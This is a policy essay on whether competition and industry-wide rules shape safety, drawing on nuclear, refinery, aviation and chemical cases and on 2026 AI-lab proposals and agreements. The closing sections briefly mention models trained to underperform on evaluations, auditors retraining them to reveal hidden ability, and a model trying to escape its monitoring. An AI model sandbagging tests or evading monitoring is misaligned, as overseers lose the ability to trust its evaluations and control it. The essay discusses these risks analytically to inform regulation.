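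Customers do little to reward a careful airline. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. He concludes that market failures leave the mainstream carriers with similar levels of safety, though in theory some should offer more than others.

### Reactors sold into a competitive market

Nuclear power provides evidence closer to an experiment. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at these reactors with how it changed over the same years at reactors the utilities kept, which removes any trend common to both groups.

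The reactors had fewer malfunctions, fires and serious enforcement actions under their new owners, and workers received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but they did not show the neglect of safety that some policymakers had feared. The plants also produced more electricity. Hausman thinks safety and output both improved because a working reactor was very profitable at market prices, which gave its owner a strong reason to prevent faults that might shut it down. Dafoe expects competition to reward this kind of safety work.

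Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that competition had made the plants less safe.

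Hausman does not conclude that markets can replace regulation. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and the law limits what a plant's owner must pay after one, so the owner has too little private incentive to prevent it. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. An owner that expects to close a plant soon anyway may skip repairs.

### One refiner's record

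Oil refiners sell much the same products but haven't been equally careful. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept investigating that plant and began inspecting refineries across the country in June 2007. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the results up to February 2010. The table shows its counts for the four companies with the most citations. A wilful violation shows plain indifference to workers' safety or intentional disregard for it.

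| Company | All citations | Wilful violations |
|---|---|---|
| BP (two refineries) | 862 | 829 |
| Sunoco | 127 | 8 |
| ConocoPhillips | 119 | 4 |
| Citgo | 101 | 2 |

BP had 97 per cent of the industry's wilful violations, but that figure exaggerates the difference between BP and its rivals. OSHA classed 760 of BP's violations as "egregious", which allows it to fine a company for each instance of the same fault. At BP's Ohio refinery, 39 of 42 wilful citations were egregious, according to ISHN's *OSHA hammers BP again* (2010). BP was also contesting the fines.

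Even so, BP behaved differently from its rivals. OSHA officials said they treated the company more harshly because it failed to correct the kinds of problems that caused the Texas City explosion, even after inspectors pointed them out. SEJ's *BP Faces Record Fine for '05 Refinery Explosion* (2009) relays a report that OSHA sent 271 notices about uncorrected hazards at the Texas City refinery. The other 53 refineries inspected had one egregious violation among them, according to StrategicRISK's *Safety inspectors cite two BP refineries 760 times for safety violations*.

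A company can be much safer than its worst rival and still be unsafe. An investigating panel led by former secretary of state James Baker wrote that BP was not the only refiner with a deficient safety culture. In April 2010 a fire at a Tesoro refinery killed seven workers. A safety specialist at the steelworkers' union said that refiners trying to cut costs had stretched the time between major overhauls from two or three years to between three and five. If he is right, cost pressure lowered standards across the industry while BP remained worse than the rest.

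BP had a very low rate of recorded injuries before the Texas City explosion, but preventing falls and cuts is a different job from keeping flammable chemicals under control. This should worry anyone who judges AI labs by their everyday record. EHS Today's *OSHA Proposes $3 Million in Fines for BP-Husky Refinery Safety Violations* reports that BP was still citing injury rates in 2010, when it answered charges over the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio by pointing to the low rate there.

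### Boeing's race with Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which a company seems to have set aside its engineering habits to keep pace with a rival. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing then decided to put new engines on its existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

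Official inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX crashes only partly support the view that competition was to blame. The Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee made the strongest case for it, concluding in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure and that its efforts to save money and protect the schedule had endangered passengers. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a reason to play down the plane's new software. An international panel of aviation regulators found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work for the government, but did not trace that pressure to competition with Airbus.

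Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first 737 MAX crash, and competition was not one of them. The factors included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the reliance on one sensor and a badly calibrated replacement part. Accident investigators concentrate on technical and operational causes, so their list is only weak evidence that commercial pressure didn't contribute. But the aircraft already carried a second sensor, which Boeing used when it corrected the software. A safer design might have taken little extra time, so the race with Airbus can't be the whole explanation.

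Boeing also had plenty to lose. American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months, at enormous cost to the company. The prospect of a costly shutdown may have made reactor owners more careful, but it did not prevent Boeing's mistake.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

These cases show that companies in the same market can differ in safety, but not that a careful company improves the others. The clearest attempts to raise safety across companies have been industry schemes, and the nuclear industry's has the best reputation.

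In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Other operators saw that one more accident might close every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's reactors.

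INPO could pressure companies as well as advise them. It rated every plant and told the chief executives of the other companies the results, and the industry's mutual insurer considered the ratings when setting premiums. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case.

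Insurance also gave well-run companies a financial reason to care about badly run ones. By 1987 federal law required about $660 million of financial cover for an accident (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). Much of that sum would have come from a charge on every reactor in the country, wherever the accident happened. Most operators were also regulated utilities with their own territories, so they could teach one another without losing customers.

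Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because every operator was a member, which left no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own inspections and training requirements in the same years.

### Chemical companies without an iron fist

The American chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes with over 100 management practices.

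The codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and the association never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways a scheme like this can fail. Poor performers may join for the good name, members may sign the codes without following them, and some companies may rely on others' efforts to maintain a reputation they all share.

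King and Lenox tested the scheme on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the result with emissions from plants of similar size making similar products. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement. Members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, though this difference was not significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies.

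The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members improved faster once the scheme began. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside it. If so, a standard can influence companies that never adopted it, even when many adopters shirk.

The scheme did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Using a main method that tries to correct for the kind of company that joins, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 per cent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller figure, 0.66 per 100 plants. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies use shared advice mainly when it saves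 them money, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on its neighbours.

Critics of Responsible Care wanted outside checks. The trade association told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with independent verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that it had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). Inspections may achieve little if nobody punishes firms for bad results.

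An industry self-regulation scheme can also weaken the motive companies had for creating it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after the chemical industry began such a scheme, an accident at one company did less harm to the others. Members gained this protection whether or not they polluted less, so they had less reason to police one another.

### Which conditions AI developers share

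| | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Dozens | 130 to 160 members among some 1,500 companies | About a dozen |
| Who inspects | Staff from other plants, and a regulator | Each company itself | Each lab, and evaluators whom some labs invite in |
| Worst penalty for ignoring the standard | The regulator closes the plant | Expulsion, which nobody suffered | A fine of up to $1 million in California, or $3 million in New York |
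| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Pace of change | Reactors run for decades | Occasional new processes | A new leading model about every seven weeks |

AI's clearest advantage is that it has few developers. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that in a small group, one member may value a shared benefit enough to contribute more than its share. A large lab with a lot to lose from public distrust of AI might therefore fund safety research or help a weaker rival, even if others contributed nothing.

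AI developers only partly share a reputation. California sued OpenAI, not its competitors, over the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's board crisis led some of its customers to look for a second supplier. A lab that expects to gain from a rival's accident has much less reason to prevent it than a reactor owner had after Three Mile Island. This incentive could change if one disaster led governments to restrict every lab.

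Labs also risk more by helping one another. A nuclear operator could explain its procedures to a visiting engineer without losing customers, but an AI lab's procedures may reveal how to build a better model. Antitrust law is another obstacle because it often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members, as King and Lenox note.

AI labs are harder to inspect than reactors because their products change so quickly. INPO's staff could return to the same reactor and check whether the operator had fixed last year's faults. An AI evaluator who returns after a year will find different models, often with abilities that nobody tested the year before. Outsiders also have no data on AI labs comparable to the emissions data King and Lenox used, which federal law required plants to report every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many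 industries.

The biggest difference between AI and these industries may be who suffers the harm. A reactor owner loses a valuable plant in an accident, and BP and Boeing both paid heavily for theirs. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer may lose little. A standards body like the one Hassabis has proposed could inspect labs, but unlike INPO, it would have no regulator behind it with proven power to shut down a dangerous operation.

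## Would rules binding the whole industry make one lab's culture unimportant?

Nuclear operators could discipline one another partly because a regulator could close a plant. In the second half of 2026, leaders of several AI labs and some outsiders proposed rules or standards for AI developers. The sceptics' argument implies that one lab's habits would hardly matter if rules bound every lab.

In Gan's model, when three labs race and each puts half its computing power into capability research, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule cut that share to 5 per cent for every lab, the chance would fall to 40 per cent. If one lab made the same cut alone, its rivals would cut their shares only from 50 to 44 per cent, and the chance would fall to 65 per cent. The lone lab's cut would achieve 28 per cent of the rule's reduction in risk, a little less than the lab's one-third share of the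 industry. This supports the sceptics' preference for binding rules, but not their claim that one lab changes almost nothing.

### Amodei's five principles

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the principles for a federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. The law would cover only frontier companies:

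1. Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, much as supervisors work inside banks.
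4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he doesn't propose any levels.

Mandatory testing makes racing less attractive to a careless lab, because a regulator could block its model after it had paid for the training. The waiting period slows everyone but does little to reduce the reward for being first. In the earlier example, a lab's three-month lead grew to 15 months of progress at the old pace once AI made its research five times as fast. If both labs must wait 90 days, the leader's research speeds up just as the rival finishes its model, and the gap again reaches 15 months by the time the rival's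 wait ends. The wait does give people three more months to study the models.

The fifth principle could reduce that reward, because a leader whose safety work wasn't good enough would have to stop at the threshold while its rivals caught up.

### OpenAI's limits

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI better. He wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0.69 for this model if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

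On one general measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit on such a measure could therefore stop a lab before it reached a danger lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

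Perplexity also misses a great deal. Mint's *Explained* lists problems Pachocki himself identifies, including that labs use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have let OpenAI make nearly all of its progress in those years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says labs' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

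On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, their reason is that people could lose control of even an AI that shared human values perfectly if they could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold.

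Industry-wide rules could reward a careful lab. If labs had to show that they could monitor their models before going further, the lab that solved monitoring first could continue while its rivals waited. But every lab would also have a reason to claim that it had solved monitoring, so somebody else would have to judge. OpenAI's essay doesn't specify who would judge or what would happen to a lab that broke the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI still wouldn't know this under an agreement that nobody checked.

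Hassabis's proposed standards body would at least give labs a common tester. If every lab had to pass the same tests before a release, none could win customers by skipping them. But tests before release would not slow a lab that used its best model internally to build the next one.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for the US government, and would start with the simplest. The government could temporarily stop all work on more capable models, for instance by making labs use all their computing power to serve customers. It could instead set minimum shares, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, so a lab could no longer speed up that research much by taking computing power from customers or safety.

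Another option is to let labs use an AI model in their research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This is at least three times as long as the wait Amodei proposed. The rule would have little effect if AI turned out to speed up research only slightly, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is coming might accept it.

The group would prefer a cap on risk to the other options if governments could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate in advance the danger each company poses, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. The group admits that this limit is enormously high. Three companies at the limit for 18 months would together run about a 42 per cent risk. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

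| Proposal | What somebody has to verify | Who would enforce it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Which model did each piece of research, and whether exempt work was really about safety | A federal agency | A law, and a test for "much more capable" |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity on comparable data, and whether people can still monitor the model | Unspecified | A first limit, a milestone and a verifier |
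| Hassabis's standards body | How the model performs before release | The body itself | A regulator that can stop a lab |
| Minimum computing shares | Who uses the computing power, and whether the lab publishes its safety research | The US government, through auditors inside labs | A legal requirement and experienced auditors |
| Cap on risk | How dangerous each company's future work will be | The US government, relying on outside assessors | Assessors who can make reliable estimates |

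### What exists so far

The nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

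The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, doesn't limit speed and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. In Gan's model, labs race as fast under the accord as before, because each still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could still lower risk if the audits led labs to do more safety work, but the model doesn't measure how well audits do that. In November, Altman suggested that labs use the accord's promise on standards to discuss perplexity, so the accord may at least give them a place to negotiate.

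In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter shows that many people inside the labs want outside limits, though they asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown.

Axios reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either country's labs may build.

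### Trump, competition law and China

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump answered, "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Even so, a federal limit on the pace of AI development would face a president who has rejected the idea.

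Trump's refusal also makes a private agreement harder, because Amodei thinks some coordination needs government support and Trump seems unlikely to give it. Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like one. Gan notes that under official US guidance, certain joint ventures and standard-setting projects are judged by their benefits and harms instead of being banned outright. Standards for safety tests may therefore be easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise concerns.

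Competition from China limits how long American rules could slow the frontier. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese labs would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because they now depend partly on American models and methods. The group thinks a slowdown would still be worthwhile, since China might follow and the US could speed up again if it didn't. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. A rule with no such limit cuts it to 6 per cent but makes takeoff last 69 months instead of 18. So the rules the US could adopt alone might leave a lot of risk for the labs to manage.

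An agreement with China could last longer, but China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Alberto reports that the state newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. He sees the restrictions as a way to make an American slowdown safe, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer.

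### Would the rules favour the companies that wrote them?

Many critics of Anthropic see its proposals as regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that rules made for labs with large legal teams let incumbents keep newcomers out (Freedom Bunker).

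Amodei answers that the law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption protects most start-ups, but a new company would bear the full cost of the rules just as it became large enough to challenge Anthropic. In Gan's model, keeping that company out would probably make the race safer, because extra labs add risk. But customers might pay more, and a few companies would hold more power.

According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the accusation, because he thinks capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the debate over AI and distrusts the industry. But some of Anthropic's lobbying was private until October 2026, when a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part about whether federal rules would override state laws. By the end of November, Amodei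 was insisting that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. This suggests that public scrutiny can change what a lab asks for, but it supports Tabarrok's view only if the scrutiny comes in time.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to Amodei's earlier work. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed letting officials block models only over four specific dangers and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. But it didn't explain how those safeguards would work, and the worry is real. A federal judge has already ruled that one of the government's measures against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for criticism.

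The AI Futures Project takes into account the danger that officials could use a rule to punish a company they dislike. That would be harder with a minimum computing share, which applies equally to every frontier company and makes violations easier for outsiders to see. The group prefers a cap on risk, which would be among the easiest rules to abuse because it depends on an assessor's judgement, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased.

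### What culture still does under a rule

A binding rule would make a lab's willingness to slow down less important, because every lab would have to slow down, but it would make the lab's honesty more important. The AI Futures Project warns that a lab could train its models to do badly on the tests that trigger stricter limits. Auditors could try to catch this by retraining the model on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. The group also thinks that harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how labs use their computing power. But interviews reveal little if staff have learned not to talk about problems.

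A lab could also obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. If a rule reserved a minimum share of computing power for outside customers, a lab could sell that share to a friendly company that used it to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban such purchases, but a lab's lawyers could look for another way around the rule. Under Amodei's waiting period, a lab might release four slightly better models in a row and argue that none was "much more capable" than the last. It might also describe capability research as safety work. Regulators could close each gap once they found it, but in a fast takeoff they might have only weeks to do so.

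Careful work would still reduce risk even if every lab obeyed the rules in full. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent in a race, and from 5.8 to 4.1 per cent under a common rule with no deadline. The rule reduces the risk far more than the extra safety work does, but that work still removes slightly less than 30 per cent of the risk in both cases.

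A cap on risk could turn a good safety culture into a commercial advantage. The AI Futures Project expects assessors to ask whether a lab would follow its emergency plans, for instance by withdrawing a model that tried to escape its monitoring. If one lab's habits halved the danger of each step forward, it could take twice as many steps as its rival under the same monthly cap. The rival would have a reason to copy those habits, or to persuade the assessors that it already had them. The group expects companies to put this kind of pressure on assessors and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist it.

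### Does a pledge help or delay a law?

A lab's culture also affects which rules exist, because labs lobby. In his June essay, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He had concluded that stricter laws in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks, and that transparency was all that seemed possible. By June he wanted mandatory testing and the power to block models, and thought policymakers were at least a year behind the technology. A trusted lab's modest request can make a law easier to pass, but can also give lawmakers an excuse to stop there. Nobody can tell whether lawmakers would have passed anything stronger without Anthropic's advice.

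Voluntary pledges can also either help or delay legislation. The frameworks labs wrote for themselves gave lawmakers something to build on. A pledge like the White House accord could instead delay a law. It says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and a politician who opposes regulation can point to the signatures as proof that companies are already acting.

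Whether a lab's pledge can be used to argue against legislation depends largely on what the lab asks for alongside it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, because laws take time. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and says self-regulation isn't enough, which makes the measures harder to use as an argument against legislation. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November gives governments no specific role, so an opponent of regulation could more easily offer it as a substitute for laws.

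Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for independent audits but wants Anthropic to explain how they would have any force. Anthropic could give Congress some evidence for choosing between 60 and 90 days by publishing what it lost by waiting its own 14 days and what its staff learned about each model in that time.
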